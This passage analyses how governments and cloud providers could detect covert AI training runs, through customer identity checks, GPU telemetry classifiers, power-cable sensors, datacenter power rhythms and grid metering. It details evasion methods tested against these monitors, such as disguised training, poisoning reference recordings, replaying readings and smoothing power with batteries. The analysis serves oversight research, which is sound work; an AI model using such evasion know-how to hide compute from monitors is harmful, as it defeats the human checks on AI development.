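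A check that applied only to very large customers would not have caught this rental. At $2 per chip-hour, $28,000 buys 14,000 chip-hours, less than a five-thousandth of what a 10^26 FLOP run needs, and it would have bought fewer at AWS's list prices at the time, which were much higher. Commerce's January 2024 proposal would have been more relevant because it had no minimum size. The intermediary would probably have counted as a foreign reseller, which would have required it to verify the university's identity. But AWS would have had to obtain a copy of the reseller's written procedures, not its list of customers. The proposal also would not in itself have barred the university from renting the chips.

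This case matters little if a government is using the records to find large training runs, because nobody can train a leading model for $28,000. But it is a clear failure if the records are meant to keep particular chips away from particular users, and it could happen again through any number of other small accounts.

In a later and much larger case, the *Wall Street Journal* reported in November 2025 that INF Tech, a Shanghai company, had arranged to use about 2,300 of NVIDIA's Blackwell chips in a Jakarta data center. The Indonesian telecommunications company Indosat had bought the chips, which came in 32 server racks. A rental of all 32 would be more than seven times the limit in the November 2026 rule.

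The provider in Jakarta reportedly knew who would use the chips, and the arrangement was legal at the time, so poor records do not seem to have been the problem. Under the new rule, the same basic facts, where the customer is headquartered and the number of chips, would be enough to show that someone needed a license.

### Shell companies and resellers

A shell company has no real business and can hold an account on someone else's behalf. Registry checks confirm the company exists, but they may not reveal who directs it. Egan and Heim noted in 2023 that shell companies had recently caused trouble for the Treasury unit that enforces the banking rules. They expected malicious buyers of computing to keep trying to hide their identities.

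In September 2023 a committee that advises the president on telecommunications security concluded that identity checks "would be unlikely to decrease" abuse of US servers by foreign attackers. The committee also expected the checks to increase demand for stolen identities, according to the Internet Infrastructure Coalition. The government first ordered the checks to catch hackers who rent a cheap server for a few days and then move on, and the committee's conclusions are a strong objection to using them for that purpose.

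Using a shell company is less effective for buying a very large training run. The buyer has to pay well over $100 million, negotiate with a sales team and keep the account open for months. A new company with few employees and no known investors would stand out, and the provider could refuse to proceed until it learned where the money came from. Because there are few customers of this size, Egan and Heim also suggest that government staff investigate some of them directly, which would be impractical for millions of small accounts.

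Most resellers have nothing to hide, but they may be reluctant to give a provider their customer lists because the provider could take those customers. Commerce could not estimate how many foreign resellers there were, because only providers had that information. It guessed that roughly half of US providers had at least one. Its proposal would have required providers to end their relationship with a foreign reseller within 30 days if they knew it had failed to fix problems with its checks.

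A government can also demand customers' names directly. According to the Federal Register, the January 2026 policy on chip exports to China requires license applicants to list the remote users who are located in, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered in, China, Russia or any of six other places. This avoids the conflict between reseller and provider, since the list goes to the government. But it works only if the applicant can find out who the users are, and a list made before the export will not include customers who sign up later.

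### Privacy

The Internet Infrastructure Coalition objected to both the collection of identity documents and its cost. People under repressive governments may depend on private access to US services, and others don't want to hand over their documents. The coalition predicted that some of these people would give false information or move to foreign providers. Stored identity documents can also attract thieves.

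Most of these objections apply to checking every customer rather than only the largest ones. A company that spends $100 million on computing is hardly anonymous, and Egan and Heim point out that it will already have given its bank much the same information.

The January 2024 proposal would have required providers to describe the tools they used to detect large training runs by foreign customers. The coalition objected that providers often can't monitor the software their customers run and lack the expertise to judge it, so they should be allowed to rely on what customers tell them.

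A government could go further and compel providers to open customers' data. But if the customer encrypted the data and holds the only key, or if the provider has built its machines so that its own staff can't see inside, the provider has nothing readable to hand over. It would have to redesign the system to include a way in, and a thief who found it could steal model weights or medical records. Egan and Heim compare this to the 2016 dispute in which the FBI tried to make Apple help unlock an attacker's iPhone and Apple refused. They expect a similar backlash from industry if oversight of computing seriously affects privacy. CALEA, the wiretapping law, avoids part of this problem by requiring a telephone carrier to decrypt a customer's messages only if the carrier supplied the encryption and can undo it.

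Egan and Heim propose a compute threshold that providers can apply without inspecting customers' content. Providers need only the chip-hours and the details of the order, which they already have. A record that a named company rented 38,000 H100s for 90 days contains no code or training data, and nobody could reconstruct the model from it.

Such a record can still be commercially sensitive. A rival could use it to estimate when a new model was coming and roughly how large it was. The provider already has this information, but each government office or competing provider that receives a copy adds to the risk of a leak. The 2024 proposal would have limited access to identity records to staff who needed them, and the same limit could cover usage records. Private set intersection would also help by letting providers learn which customers they share without exchanging complete lists.

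This defense covers only part of what Egan and Heim propose. They also want providers to watch for general patterns of use that don't fit the customer's stated purpose, such as signs of training by a company that said it would only run finished models. Providers can't detect that from chip-hours alone, so they would need measurements such as network traffic, which reveal more about what the customer is doing.

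## Can chip readings show that a customer is training a model?

If a customer rents 40,000 chips and says it will only run finished models, the provider can't confirm this from billing records. It would need workload classification, which means using measurements such as power draw and memory use to infer whether a machine is training, running inference or doing something else.

In 2024, Heim and colleagues thought chip readings could probably show that a customer is training a model, but the evidence came mostly from researchers classifying jobs they had run themselves. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (April 2026), Ansari still rated the method ready for use only with cooperative customers, because nobody had systematically tested it on customers who disguise their work. Rahman and Tajdari published such a test in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (June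 2026). Rahman works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose draft treaty would restrict training but allow inference, so it depends on telling them apart.

### Why training leaves a trace

Training takes about three times as much computing per token as inference because it includes a backward pass. Rahman and Tajdari call this a fundamental constraint because the extra computing uses extra energy and a developer can't train a model without the backward pass.

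Training takes about three times as many operations per token as inference because of the backward pass. The provider can't use this difference to identify training, since it doesn't know how many tokens a customer is processing. A chip working at full speed performs roughly the same number of operations per second for both, so training mostly means fewer tokens per second rather than three times the power draw. An inference service that handled three times as many tokens would use about as much energy as the training run.

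Some kinds of inference are easy to tell apart from training. When a chatbot writes an answer, the chips read the model's weights from memory for each new token, and their arithmetic units are idle much of the time. Training processes many tokens at once and keeps those units busier, but so does reading a long prompt. Rahman and Tajdari tried 286 configurations of non-training work on an H100 and measured how many operations the chip performed for each byte it moved to or from memory. In 101 of them, the figure was within the range for training, so a simple cutoff would confuse the two far too often.

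Changes in the readings over time are more informative. A training run repeats the same cycle for days or months, so the chips' power draw and activity tend to follow a regular pattern. The load on an inference service instead depends on when people use it. In training, memory use also climbs at the start, as the program allocates space for gradients and intermediate results, and then levels off.

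### Learning from labeled runs

Writing rules for all these patterns by hand would be difficult, so researchers train a classifier. They run known programs, record the readings and label each recording "training", "inference" or "other". They cut the recordings into short windows and reduce each window to summary numbers, called features, such as the average power draw or how much it varied. A learning algorithm finds combinations of features that separate the labels, and the researchers test the classifier on recordings they held back.

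The best-known early data set came from a computing cluster at MIT. *The MIT Supercloud Workload Classification Challenge* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2022) describes 3,430 labeled jobs, which the researchers ran themselves using common neural networks for images, language and graphs. They recorded seven readings from each GPU, covering how busy the chip and its memory were, memory used and free, two temperatures and power draw. One of their classifiers identified which of 26 network designs was running with 93 percent accuracy, using one minute of readings from the middle of a job. Its accuracy was only 82 percent using the first minute, possibly because most programs begin by loading data in similar ways.

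In *An Evaluation of Low Overhead Time Series Preprocessing Techniques*, Weiss, McDonald and colleagues (2022) identified which kind of neural network a job was training with above 95 percent accuracy by summarizing the whole job instead of a single minute. Policy papers often cite this figure. Ansari describes it as accuracy in identifying AI training, but every labeled job was AI training, so the classifier never had to separate training from inference.

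Even for that task, the 95 percent accuracy figure may be overstated. Many jobs used several GPUs, so the 3,430 jobs produced 19,481 recordings. Weiss and colleagues describe dividing the recordings between a learning set and a test set, but don't mention keeping recordings from the same job in the same set. The classifier may therefore have been tested on recordings nearly identical to ones it had learned from. Heim and colleagues noted that the study had used standardized software on only a few hardware setups. They also said that even a 5 percent error rate might be too high if each error could lead a provider to report an innocent customer.

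### The 2026 experiment

Rahman and Tajdari trained their classifier to separate training from everything else. They recorded nine readings every second: how busy the chip and its memory were, memory used, power draw, temperature, two clock speeds, and the data sent and received over the link between the GPU and the rest of the server. All nine come from NVIDIA's management library, which works through the driver.

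They made 1,404 runs on nine NVIDIA GPU models, from a laptop chip to the B200, using about 117 GPU-hours. Of these, 867 were training, 352 were inference and 185 were other work, such as physics simulations, cryptocurrency mining and video rendering. They tried to disguise 421 of the training runs.

They cut the recordings into 30-second windows and calculated 166 features for each. Their classifier was a random forest of 400 decision trees. Each tree sorts a window by a series of yes-or-no tests on its features, and the forest combines the results into a probability that the window shows training.

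The classifier classified 98.2 percent of windows correctly. It flagged 98.9 percent of real training (its detection rate) and 3.06 percent of other work (its false-alarm rate). The paper introduces these figures as a baseline without disguises, but they cover 1,396 runs, so they must include nearly all the disguised ones.

Rahman and Tajdari kept all windows from one run together, which avoids the possible flaw in the MIT result. But the classifier could still learn from other runs of the same program. In a stricter test, they left out one undisguised program at a time, and accuracy averaged 97.6 percent. This test better indicates how the classifier would do with honest customers, because a provider has mostly never seen their programs.

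The classifier was also at least 99.4 percent accurate at classifying undisguised work on a GPU model it had not seen, after learning from the other eight. But when it learned from a single consumer GPU, its accuracy on data center chips was often below 50 percent. A provider therefore needs labeled runs from several kinds of chip, but it might not have to collect a full new set for each generation.

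### Five rounds of disguised training

The two researchers then took turns playing evader and defender. In each of five rounds, they designed new disguises to exploit the current classifier's weaknesses, then retrained it on the results. By the end they had 20 families of disguise.

| Round | Broad class of disguise | Detected by the previous classifier | Detected after retraining on other disguises |
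|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Changing how busy the chip looks | 6–96% | 59–100% |
| 2 | Using less memory, imitating other work | 20–95% | 80–100% |
| 3 | Making training resemble inference | 48–57% | 87–100% |
| 4, one GPU | Combining several disguises | 83–100% | 98–100% |
| 4, several GPUs | Spreading the signs across chips | 71–100% | 99.6–100% |
| 5 | Exploiting knowledge of the classifier itself | 6–100% | 43–87% |

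Once trained on examples of a disguise, the classifier detected that disguise every time. The last column shows a harder test, in which Rahman and Tajdari retrained the classifier on all the disguises but one, then tested it on that one. Excluding round 5, detection averaged 95.2 percent. It was at least 99.6 percent for all four families that used several GPUs, the situation closest to a large training run.

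The 95.2 percent figure somewhat overstates the classifier's performance, because the retrained classifier had usually seen similar disguises from the same round. A provider facing a new type of disguise would get results closer to those in the third column. When disguises that made training resemble inference first appeared, the existing classifier caught only about half of them.

In round 5, when the evader could inspect the classifier, some disguises escaped detection 94 percent of the time. Retraining the classifier on other disguises of this type raised average detection to 87 percent for one family but only 43 percent for another, which involved light fine-tuning. Light fine-tuning adjusts a small number of weights in an existing model and needs far less computing than training a new one, so the low detection rate is a bigger problem for a rule that covers all training than for one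 that starts at 10^26 FLOP.

Rahman and Tajdari compare round 5 to a developer stealing the classifier from a regulator. They have also publicly released their classifier and invited others to attack it, which is a sensible way to find weaknesses. But a provider that used the published version would give every customer the advantage the evader had in round 5, so a provider would have to train its own version and keep it secret.

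Disguising training also costs the customer money. Several methods slow the run by mixing training with other work or idle time. If only a tenth of the chips' time went to training, a run that would normally cost $164 million (38,000 H100s for 90 days at $2 per chip-hour) would need about $1.6 billion of computing. Rahman and Tajdari conclude that such disguises make no economic sense for the largest models, although they did not measure the performance penalty of beating the classifier. Their conclusion seems weaker for a company with a popular chatbot, which could mix in plenty of real inference that it would be paying for anyway.

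### Most flags could be false

A classifier that is 98 percent accurate can still be wrong about most of the jobs it flags, if training is rare. Take a provider with 100 training jobs among 10,000 others, and apply the published rates once to each job:

true flags = 0.989 × 100 ≈ 99

false flags = 0.0306 × 10,000 = 306

Only about a quarter of the 405 flagged jobs would be training. In the experiment, 97 percent of flagged windows were training, but that was because training made up about half of all windows.

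The example also applies the published rates to whole jobs, but they are rates for 30-second windows. A job has 2,880 windows a day, so at a false-alarm rate of 3.06 percent, an average harmless job would have 88 flagged windows every day. If the errors were random, half of all harmless jobs would be flagged at least once within 12 minutes. A provider therefore can't investigate a customer over a single flagged window.

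The provider could instead wait until most of the windows in an hour looked like training. This would remove almost all the false alarms if the errors were random, but they probably aren't, because an inference service that resembles training at noon will probably still resemble it at one o'clock. In the extreme case, the same 3.06 percent of jobs would cause all the errors, and the provider would still have 306 false flags however long it watched. The published rates don't show which case is closer to the truth, so a provider would have to measure errors per job on its own customers before relying on the classifier.

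Observing a job for longer might also help detect disguised training. If the classifier flagged 43 percent of the windows in each run in round 5, such a run would stand out within hours from harmless jobs, which have 3 percent of their windows flagged. Longer observation would help much less if the 43 percent is an average across some runs that the classifier caught easily and others that it missed almost entirely.

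The provider can avoid most false alarms by looking at cluster size first. Heim and colleagues suggest that it identify which of its hardware setups could efficiently train a leading model and check only the customers who use them. Suppose 50 of the 10,100 jobs run on these setups, and 20 of those are training. At the published rates, the provider would get about 20 true flags and one false one. It would not check the other 80 training jobs, but they are too small to matter unless they are parts of one large run that was split up.

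There are so few cases that people can do some of the checking. Heim and colleagues also want the provider to ask customers what they plan to run, compare the answers with the classifier's results and follow up when the two disagree or the result is uncertain. The provider can adjust how readily the classifier flags a job. A regulator searching for secret training might accept more false alarms to miss fewer cases, while a provider would probably want fewer false alarms, to avoid wrongly accusing its customers.

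### Untested clusters and customers

Screening by size leaves the provider with large clusters, for which there is the least evidence. Rahman and Tajdari used single servers with at most eight GPUs, whereas a run on 38,000 GPUs would span 4,750 such servers. The largest model they trained had 70 billion weights. They expect bigger runs to remain recognizable because the chips have to exchange so much data. This is plausible, and the results with several GPUs support it, but those results cover only four families of disguise on single servers.

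The paper attributes those results partly to the classifier recognizing traffic on NVLink, the fast connection between GPUs in a server. But none of the nine readings measures NVLink traffic. The classifier may have detected side effects of that traffic, such as small changes in power draw while chips wait for data. A provider could do better by adding traffic measurements from its own network switches.

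The inference and other work in the experiment also differed from what large customers run. Rahman and Tajdari say they didn't test data processing, predictive analytics, or inference for many simultaneous users. Serving many users at once is the main job of a large inference cluster, so the false-alarm rate for the customers who matter most could be quite different from 3.06 percent. The detection rate is also uncertain because the types of training they list don't include reinforcement learning, much of which is inference.

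The tests included only NVIDIA chips released since 2020, so the results don't cover Google's TPUs, Amazon's Trainium or chips from AMD and Huawei. All the disguises were written in PyTorch, the software most AI developers use. A developer that can write its own low-level chip code might find others.

Providers are well placed to fill these gaps, but doing so would cost more than the original research. At $2 per chip-hour, the computing for all 1,404 runs would cost about $234, while one hour of labeled training on 38,000 H100s would cost $76,000. Heim and colleagues suggest that providers with similar hardware pool their recordings. A provider could also ask willing customers to label runs they are already doing, which would cost almost nothing and give it examples of real work.

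### The cost of taking readings

Reading the nine values once a second doesn't measurably slow the customer's work. For 38,000 chips, it produces about 30 billion numbers a day, or roughly 120 gigabytes if each takes four bytes. A company with a data center of this size could easily handle that much data, and managed services such as CoreWeave's already collect similar readings to find faults. Staff to investigate the flags would cost more than collecting the data.

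More detailed measurements can make a job run far more slowly. *Wave* (Xu, Gong and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for overseeing models without seeing their contents. It uses Nsight Compute, an NVIDIA tool for finding out why code is slow. Rahman and Tajdari put the added running time at 1,200 to 5,300 percent, so a 90-day training run would take 13 to 54 times as long, or about 3 to 13 years.

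The slowdown occurs because Nsight Compute runs each small piece of a program several times and collects different measurements on each pass, as described in *KEET* (2026), a paper on using AI to explain the performance of GPU programs. A provider could limit the slowdown by using the tool only for occasional spot checks, but this would not work for continuous monitoring.

WAVE also differs in purpose. It checks whether a model running inference is at least, or at most, as large as its owner claims, according to the researchers' code repository, sept-usc's *Wave*. This could reveal a company that sells access to a large model but runs a smaller one. The nine readings haven't been shown to measure a model's size, so the two methods are not really substitutes.

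Rahman and Tajdari's readings contain no code, weights or training data, which they argue protects privacy. However, the MIT research used very similar readings to identify which of 26 network designs a job used. A provider that stores the readings may therefore be able to learn something about a customer's model, at least if it uses a known design. The provider could reduce this risk by keeping only the classifier's result and deleting the readings after a short time.

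### When the customer controls the driver

All the detection rates depend on the readings being genuine. In Rahman and Tajdari's cloud scenario, the customer controls its own programs but not the operating system. That arrangement matches a managed service, but not a typical virtual machine or bare-metal rental, where the customer runs the driver and could send the provider false numbers.

On some bare-metal servers, the provider could still get two of the nine readings, power draw and temperature, from the management controller, but the published rates don't apply to a classifier that uses only those two. The provider could at least compare the controller's power reading with the one reported by the customer's software and ask about any mismatch. Power sensors outside the machine might also provide readings that don't depend on the driver.

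Rahman and Tajdari assume that an AI developer running its own data center would have special hardware that prevents the developer from altering the readings and signs them so that a regulator could verify their source. Without this hardware, their results provide little evidence about a dishonest operator.

In *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026) tried to monitor GPUs without relying on trusted readings. They send a GPU puzzles and time its answers, because a chip busy with other work should respond more slowly. One puzzle is a memory-intensive search by trial and error, another is a long calculation whose steps must run in order, and a third multiplies large matrices, the operation that dominates AI work. The GPU answered more slowly when it was also running language models, and larger models generally slowed it more.

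A fourth test fills 60 gigabytes of an H100's memory with random data. At unpredictable times, it sends a query that the chip can answer quickly only if the data are still there. When the data were in the server's main memory instead, the answer arrived more than 350 milliseconds later. A language model with 72 billion weights took up enough memory to displace some of the data, and the resulting delay revealed the model's presence.

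The three puzzles have to run continuously, which uses extra power and noticeably slows other work. The memory test barely slows other work but takes up most of the chip's memory, so a provider could hardly impose it on a customer who is paying for that memory.

Monfared and colleagues ran their puzzles alongside inference, so their results show that a chip is busy, not that it is training. The researchers also report no detection or false-alarm rates. The method might be more useful for checking chips that an operator has declared idle, since any heavy use, training or not, would violate the declaration.

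## Can training be detected without trusting the operator?

An operator that controls the software on its machines could record genuine chip readings from a permitted job and replay them while the chips were training a model. A better classifier would not help, because its input would be the readings from the permitted job.

An inspector can avoid this problem by measuring the chip's power draw with a power-supply sensor that doesn't rely on the operator's hardware or software. The operator can still change the signal, but mostly by changing what the chips do, which takes time or money. A power sensor gives only one type of reading, while Rahman and Tajdari had nine, but it can take readings far more often.

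A provider could put the same kind of sensor on a machine where the customer controls the driver. Most of the research, though, deals with an inspector checking a company or government that runs its own data center and may be cheating.

### A coil around the power cable

In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) tested a sensor on a single NVIDIA H200. They clamped a Rogowski coil, a loop that senses the magnetic field around a current, onto the GPU's power cables. The coil registers changes in the current but not its steady level. They recorded its output for five seconds at a time, at ten million samples a second.

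The study used 930 recordings. Of these, 680 came from 17 open language models, with 4 to 21 billion weights, each running inference and three kinds of training ten times. The other 250 covered an idle chip and 24 kinds of non-AI work, such as sorting numbers. A classifier first decided whether a recording showed AI work and, if so, whether that work was training. It was 97 percent accurate on models it had not been trained on.

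Training was recognizable mainly by a dip in current when the program updated the weights. Memory speed limits this step, so the chip draws less power than it does during the forward and backward passes. Inference has no such step, so a sensor can distinguish the two even when both use the chip equally heavily.

The two researchers then made 680 recordings of disguised training. In the table, detection rates are 95 percent confidence intervals across the 17 models, and the slowdown varies by model.

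| Broad class of disguise | Detected with no examples of disguise | Detected after learning from the other three | Training speed lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rearranging the weight update | 100% | 100% | 28–56% |
| Slowing the work | 74–92% | 100% | 39–42% |
| Mixing training with inference | 80–100% | 99–100% | 48–56% |
| Mixing light fine-tuning with inference | 30–74% | 48–88% | 34–69% |

Light fine-tuning was hardest to detect because the weight update took up only about 1 percent of each recording, too little to change the averages the classifier relied on. Gargiulo and Kulp added a rule that detects a single short dip, which raised detection to at least 98 percent. They tuned the rule to cause no false alarms on their undisguised recordings, but it caused some on recordings they had not used for tuning.

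A run that loses 28 to 69 percent of its speed takes 1.4 to 3.3 times as long. That would add about $60 million to $370 million to the cost of a $164 million run on 38,000 H100s. The three disguises for full training would also have failed, since the detector caught them at least 99 percent of the time.

These results come from one GPU, and the inference in the tests consisted only of reading prompts, not writing answers.

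### Checking the current against declared work

Such a classifier has to learn from examples of training, including whatever disguises the inspector can think of. Scher and Thiergart suggested instead that the operator declare what its chips will run, and that inspectors record those jobs on the operator's own chips and then watch for anything that looks different. To escape notice, hidden training would have to resemble one of the declared jobs, which is harder than not resembling training.

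Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tried this on one H200 with a similar coil. The declared activities were a small language model reading prompts, the same model writing answers, and the chip sitting idle. Kimpson recorded the current for 23.4 hours in total, including during ordinary training and training disguised in five ways.

The detector, an isolation forest, learned only from the declared work. It repeatedly splits the data at random and gives a five-second window a higher anomaly score if fewer splits are needed to isolate it. Kimpson set the threshold so that 5 percent of a separate set of declared recordings exceeded it. The monitor raised an alarm when three of five consecutive windows exceeded the threshold.

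On the test day, 192 bursts of training, each lasting from 5 seconds to 4 minutes, alternated with inference. The monitor detected 188 of them, and the recording cut off the other four. The median detection delay was 3 seconds, excluding 47 bursts that began while an alarm was already on.

The monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work, but the chip was active for only half an hour of that time. If 38,000 chips each produced false alarms at the same rate, inspectors would receive about 4,300 an hour. They would probably have to ignore isolated alarms and investigate only when many chips triggered alarms at the same time, which a large training run should cause.

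The method depends heavily on the reference recordings. When Kimpson left the idle chip out of the reference entirely, the monitor was in alarm for 99.97 percent of the time the chip was idle, which inspectors would notice immediately. But when the monitor had learned only from a model writing answers, and Kimpson used idle recordings to help set the threshold, the threshold rose so far that the monitor missed all 188 bursts. It also raised no false alarms, so inspectors would have seen nothing wrong.

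An operator could cause such a failure on purpose by training a model while the inspectors make the reference recordings that set the threshold. Adding 90 seconds of training to the 28 minutes of recordings was enough to completely hide training that used the hardest disguise to detect.

Inspectors can test the monitor by running training they know about, but this works only if the test resembles what the operator might hide. With the 90 seconds mixed into the reference, the monitor still flagged more than 99 percent of ordinary training, so a test with ordinary training would probably not reveal that the reference had been altered. Inspectors would therefore have to control the chips while making the reference. They would also need to record on several days, because with a short reference from one day, the monitor flagged 29 percent of the same declared work on other days.

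With the other approach, inspectors can't assume that a classifier from one setup will work on another. Kimpson tested Gargiulo and Kulp's published classifiers on the new recordings. The classifier trained on disguised examples labeled all the prompt reading as training. The one trained without them mislabeled only 2.4 percent of the prompt reading, but missed the hardest disguise every time. Both studies used the same GPU model, but their language models and recording equipment differed.

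Comparing a chip's activity with its declared work seems best suited to a data center that has promised to run a few fixed jobs. A cloud provider has thousands of customers who keep changing their programs, and every new program would set off an alarm until someone recorded it. An alarm also shows only that the chip did something undeclared. Kimpson's monitor was in alarm 99.8 percent of the time during undeclared work that had nothing to do with AI.

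### The rhythm of a whole data center

A meter on the building's main supply would be much simpler to install and protect than sensors on every GPU, and it should pick up the regular power dips of large training runs. About once a second, all the chips draw less power while they exchange gradients. Because they do this in step, 10,000 servers produce a swing 10,000 times as large as one server does, while independent fluctuations grow only about 100-fold, the square root of 10,000.

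Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) developed a detector for this rhythm in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*. They had no recordings from a real data center, so they tested it only on simulated power data. They based the simulated training on published measurements of how GPUs and data centers draw power. For the simulated inference they used their own model, which they have not compared with real recordings.

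The rhythm of a real run drifts as chips overheat or network links slow down, and a test for one fixed frequency soon loses it. The detector therefore cuts five minutes of readings into overlapping 16-second frames and measures how strong each frequency is in each frame. It then looks for the best path through the frames, using a score that is roughly

score = average of (strength of the chosen frequency − penalty for changing frequency since the last frame)

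The method, which engineers developed to follow sounds in sonar recordings, scores paths through the frequencies over time and penalizes jumps between frequencies. A training run produces a strong signal at a frequency that shifts slowly, so a path that follows it scores well. Inference spreads its fluctuations over many frequencies, so a path that jumped between the strongest ones would lose too much to the penalty.

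At a 1 percent false-alarm rate, the detector caught at least 96 percent of undisguised training, even when the rhythm drifted a lot. The detector needs a meter that takes at least two readings a second and averages each over no more than half a second. At one reading a second, detection fell to 33 percent.

Kimpson and colleagues simulated eight ways to disguise training. Only one, making the training steps irregular, hid more than a quarter of the five-minute recordings. It doesn't slow the chips, but the model learns less from each token. In an experiment with a very small model on a real GPU, one version of this method hid 55 percent of recordings and needed 267 percent more computing to reach the same result. Another version hid 73 percent and needed 93 percent more.

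A real run lasts for months, so an inspector can combine evidence from many recordings. Combining it also deals with false alarms, which would occur about three times a day if each five minutes were tested separately at a 1 percent false-alarm rate. Using a test with a false-alarm rate of about 0.1 percent per run, the researchers caught all the runs with the more expensive disguise within six hours, and 87 percent of those with the cheaper one within a day. Nearly all of the other 13 percent would have escaped however long the inspector watched.

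If the extra cost is similar for large models, a developer could spend $317 million instead of $164 million on a training run and have about a one in eight chance of avoiding detection. A company might not accept that cost and risk, but a government that badly wanted the model could.

The detector searches for training steps that last between about 0.6 and 3.3 seconds, but the largest runs may have longer steps. For example, training a model with a trillion weights on 16 million tokens per step takes about 10^20 FLOP per step. A cluster that performs 10^26 FLOP in 90 days would need 7.5 seconds for each one. An inspector could search for longer steps, but would need longer frames, and Kimpson and colleagues have not reported how well that works.

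Batteries or capacitors between the meter and the chips are a bigger problem. They could charge while the chips communicate and discharge while the chips calculate, making the load at the meter look steady. Data centers may install them anyway to protect the electricity grid from swings in power use. The inspector would then have to put a meter between them and the chips. Other work with a regular cycle, such as inference in large scheduled batches, could cause false alarms.

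Finding the rhythm doesn't establish how large the run is. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) found that total energy gives only a loose limit. Some operations use much less energy than others, so an operator could do its declared work with low-energy operations and use the energy saved for hidden work. In one test on an A100, the hidden work amounted to 41 percent of what the chip could have done in the time, and the total energy matched that of a run with no hidden work. The paper's worst-case limit was 116 percent. It can exceed 100 because hidden work may use a faster number format than the declared work.

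### Unregistered sites on the electricity grid

All these sensors require the inspector to know where the chips are. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (Parshall, 2026) examined whether US electricity data could reveal undeclared sites. The smallest site in the study has 16 H100s, the most that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty would leave unregistered. The servers draw about 16 kilowatts, and cooling brings the total to about 26 kilowatts, about as much as 20 households use.

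A site this size would stand out on a home's electricity meter. It would also stand out on its own commercial meter, because it would run day and night. Most businesses use much less power when they are closed, so their average load is about half their peak. Of 796 measured buildings that averaged more than 50 kilowatts, only 6 typically stayed above 90 percent of their peak. Parshall concludes that inspectors could almost always identify a site with its own meter. That seems plausible, although the smallest sites fall below the comparison's 50-kilowatt cutoff.

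About 85 percent of commercial meters in the US already record usage every hour or every 15 minutes, which is enough for this analysis. Utilities have also used metering data to find smaller loads. Sacramento's utility picked out customers who averaged more than 3.8 kilowatts and gave the list to police looking for cannabis growers. In British Columbia, growers were stealing so much electricity in the early 2010s that the utility compared the power entering its local lines with the power its customers' meters recorded. The utility eventually cut the theft by more than 80 percent. Parshall estimates that each growing site used 20 to 40 kilowatts, about as much as 16 H100s.

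A site hidden behind the meter of a large factory or office building is much harder to find. Parshall assumes that the host must use at least five times as much power as the hidden chips, which leaves about 235,000 possible hosts for a site with 16 H100s. Meter data can't show which of them is hiding something, so inspectors would have to visit. If an evader used 131 such sites, enough to reach 10^26 FLOP in two years, the chance of finding at least one in n random visits would be about

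1 − (1 − 131/235,000)^n

The chance of detection reaches 95 percent after about 5,400 visits, or 2,700 a year. That is manageable, since the US workplace safety agency makes about 30,000 inspections a year. For a run of 10^25 FLOP, with only 13 sites to find, inspectors would need about 24,000 visits a year. These figures assume that an inspector who visits the right building always finds the chips, and they leave out sites that generate their own power.

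Larger sites are harder to hide. A site with 20,000 H100s would draw about 32 megawatts, and only about fifty industrial sites in the US use enough power to mask that draw.

Electricity data can reveal a suspicious load but not what the power is used for. A cryptocurrency mine and an AI cluster could look much the same, and someone would have to inspect the site to tell them apart.

### Installation and access

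| Place of the sensor | Equipment | Access | Evidence in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPU power cable | A coil for each monitored chip, and fast recording equipment | Inside the server | Real measurements on single GPUs |
| Data center's main supply | A few meters, with at least two readings a second | Electrical room | Simulated power data |
| Electricity grid | Mostly meters that utilities already have | Utility records, then visits to suspicious sites | Real building data, cases of stolen or hidden power |

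*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp et al., 2025) estimates that one external sensor for every data center chip would mean making and installing millions of devices. Measuring individual chips precisely might also require changing the server design. One sensor per rack would require far fewer devices but would measure less precisely. A few standard meters might be enough to measure a whole building's power draw, but ordinary billing data, recorded every 15 minutes, would be far too infrequent to show the rhythm of training.

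The amount of data differs even more. At Kimpson's rate of 200,000 samples a second, coils on 38,000 chips would produce about 1.3 million gigabytes a day, compared with 120 gigabytes for the nine readings that Rahman and Tajdari used. A meter on the main supply would produce less than a megabyte. A small processor beside each coil could calculate the features on the spot and discard the samples, but it would be one more device to protect from tampering.

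Recording only some of the chips would also help. If a hidden run used a tenth of a data center's chips, a random sample of 29 chips would have a 95 percent chance of including at least one of them. The operator must not know which chips the inspector picked, or it could train on the others, so the inspector might have to put a coil on every chip and record from a secret selection.

Whoever installs the sensors has to make sure all the power passes through them. Baker and colleagues suggest tamper-evident seals, video cameras, and inspections for hidden cables and unmetered backup generators. Gargiulo and Kulp expect that the regulator would probably need to monitor sensors on individual GPUs continuously and on site. This is much more intrusive than a meter in the electrical room. An independent developer may find it hard to accept, and a cloud provider would have to explain it to its customers.

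None of this is ready to use against a determined state. In 2024 Scher and Thiergart thought it would probably be difficult to classify chips' work from power measurements if a state tried to interfere. The 2026 experiments are more encouraging, but only a few researchers designed the disguises, and none of the experiments measured a real training cluster. A developer or provider could improve the evidence most quickly by putting a fast meter on a large cluster it already runs and publishing how often the detector was right.

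If governments don't trust the monitoring, they may demand more intrusive measures. *The Closing Window* (2026) mentions full access to information about what the chips are running or, as a last resort, switching the chips off and letting a rival's inspectors confirm it. A shutdown would also end the income from inference.

### What the sensors could reveal about a model

A sensor that detects training may also pick up information about the model, so both operators and customers have a reason to object to it. Attackers have used similar measurements for years. Gargiulo and Kulp cite work that recovered the design and weights of neural networks, and even users' text, from physical signals and other indirect traces.

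Stealing a model's weights through electromagnetic or power measurements has so far taken a lot of effort. *Securing Deep Learning Hardware* (2026) describes an attack on a Jetson Nano, a small NVIDIA computer, using an electromagnetic probe placed right next to the GPU's core. The attackers, who knew the model's design and chose its inputs, needed about 15 million recordings over ten days to work out its weights. *Guess My Weight* (2026) presents a method for recovering a single weight from power measurements, while a leading model has hundreds of billions of weights.

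A coil on the power cable measures the combined current of the whole GPU, which should make individual weights much harder to pick out. But *Kraken* (2026) extends electromagnetic attacks to language models and to measurements from farther away, so distance alone may not be enough protection. Kimpson and colleagues suggest that an antenna beside the rack might reveal the chips' clock speed and so give a tighter limit on hidden computing. However, the antenna could also collect the kind of signal these attacks use.

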